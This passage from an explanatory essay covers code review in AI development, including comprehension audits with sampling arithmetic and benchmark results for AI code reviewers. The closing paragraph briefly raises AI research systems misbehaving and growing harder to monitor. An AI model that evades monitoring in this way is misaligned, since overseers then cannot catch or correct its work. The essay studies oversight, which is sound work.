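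Companies could instead concentrate people's time on the changes that need it most. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes and in those that mix several kinds of work. They recommend splitting up unrelated changes and saving careful human review for the large, mixed ones. However, a one-character change to the code that scores a safety test could do serious harm, so companies would also need to consider what each change could damage.

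Reminders seem the least promising. Displaying the word "Verify" on the screen made no detectable difference in the flight simulator. Becker and colleagues list other remedies that failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the screen they hadn't looked at. Participants in the coding-agent experiment caught more silent defects just after an obvious failure, though the effect may have been brief. Planted faults may work better than reminders because they give people a reason to expect faults.

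### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit* to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors would choose a contribution, such as a new training method or the conclusions of an experiment. A contribution might consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors would study it without telling the team, then question the team for perhaps 90 minutes in a meeting called at too short notice for anyone to cram.

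The team could use AI to find and display its work, but not to analyze it or answer questions. Its members would have to explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could divide the topics, as long as at least one of them understood each important aspect. Nobody would have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field already knows.

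A single critical gap in understanding would mean failure. The company would then have to pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team closed the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw the affected releases.

Auditors could question teams about only a sample of their work. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is:

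1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

If staff didn't understand 25% of their work, a company that ran 17 audits a quarter would almost certainly discover the problem. But if only 5% of contributions would fail an audit, there is a 42% chance that all 17 audits would find nothing wrong. Both figures assume that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognized only half, the company would need 35 audits instead of 17 to detect the 25% failure rate as reliably. To find rarer failures, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that auditors look for warning signs, such as people spending little time inspecting their agents' output, but nobody has yet checked how well these signs predict a failed audit.

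The meetings would take little staff time, about 100 hours a quarter for 17 audits if four people attended each one. The larger burdens would be training expert auditors, maintaining people's understanding of work that agents now do, and delaying releases after a failure. The last two are intentional, because the aim is to stop output from growing faster than people can understand it.

Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has used the method in practice and that the grading criteria need refining. They suggest a pilot at a leading AI company in which failures would not block anything. Another weakness is that the auditors may not be independent, because they may rely on the company for income or access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, but neither commitment includes testing what staff understand.

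Audits are the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the loss of knowledge that Bainbridge described. They may not catch more faults, because someone can explain a scheduling program well and still overlook a misplaced `<=`. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they might be audited, but experiments on accountability have had mixed results.

### Letting machines review the code

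There is a strong case for relying less on human reviewers, who were never very thorough. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, developers typically missed half of the planted problems, even though no program was longer than 528 lines and they spent an average of 42 minutes on each. Few reviewers at work have that long. A company can also run an automated reviewer on every change, and each change gets the same scrutiny however many there are. If people are only skimming the code, replacing them could well make the product safer.

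Automated reviewers are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench, a test based on real bugs that people had found and fixed. Its public part has 1,000 code changes from 98 open-source projects, and each change contains one known bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments on each change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Newer models would probably do better still. A review with Opus 5 cost about $3 and took ten minutes.

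Yang and colleagues calculate that human reviewers and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people found the other half later. Human reviewers score 50% only because of how the researchers chose the bugs. The AI found 64.2% of the second half, which adds 32.1 percentage points to the human reviewers' 50. The total assumes that human reviewers would still catch everything they caught before, even with an AI reviewing the same code.

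An experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. In it, 29 developers did 72 reviews, some without AI and some starting from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4). ChatGPT's reviews covered an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as those working alone. They reported more minor issues but no more of the severe ones, and they were neither significantly faster nor more confident. They kept 89% of ChatGPT's points and mostly looked at the lines it had commented on.

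Today's AI reviewers would give people a much better starting point than GPT-4 did. But if people look mainly at the code the AI flags, they will add little to what it finds, however good it is. Some developers also received a review, presented as AI-written, that covered every planted problem. They usually kept all of it but saved no time, because they still had to read the comments and check them against the code.

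Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have done their own. This should preserve their independent judgment, but it won't save time, and the researchers didn't test it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred the opposite order, with the AI's review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

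An AI reviewer can be misled in much the same way as a person. In one CRBugBench task, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Across six leading models, reviewers opened the file with the bug 96% of the time but correctly identified the bug only 56% of the time. The models did up to 25.5% worse on 800 further tasks from one company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project.

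False alarms use up the human attention that automated review is meant to save, and CRBugBench doesn't measure them. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers that had to explain their verdicts and propose fixes accepted only 0.8% of faulty programs but rejected 16% of sound ones. If 5% of a team's changes were faulty, a reviewer with those error rates would flag about 20 of every 100 changes, and about 15 of those would be sound. These were benchmark programs, so the rates may differ for ordinary changes. Detection rates also vary between tests. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), two GPT-5 models found fewer than half of the high-severity defects.

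Yang and colleagues conclude that companies should let AI review code alone only when a change is small and a mistake would do little harm. That could still spare people a lot of routine reading and leave them more time for the other changes. Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI review can't replace human understanding in AI research until somebody has shown that the review is adequate. Showing that it catches ordinary bugs isn't enough, because the AI systems doing the research might also misbehave. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such misbehavior possible to catch are weakening.
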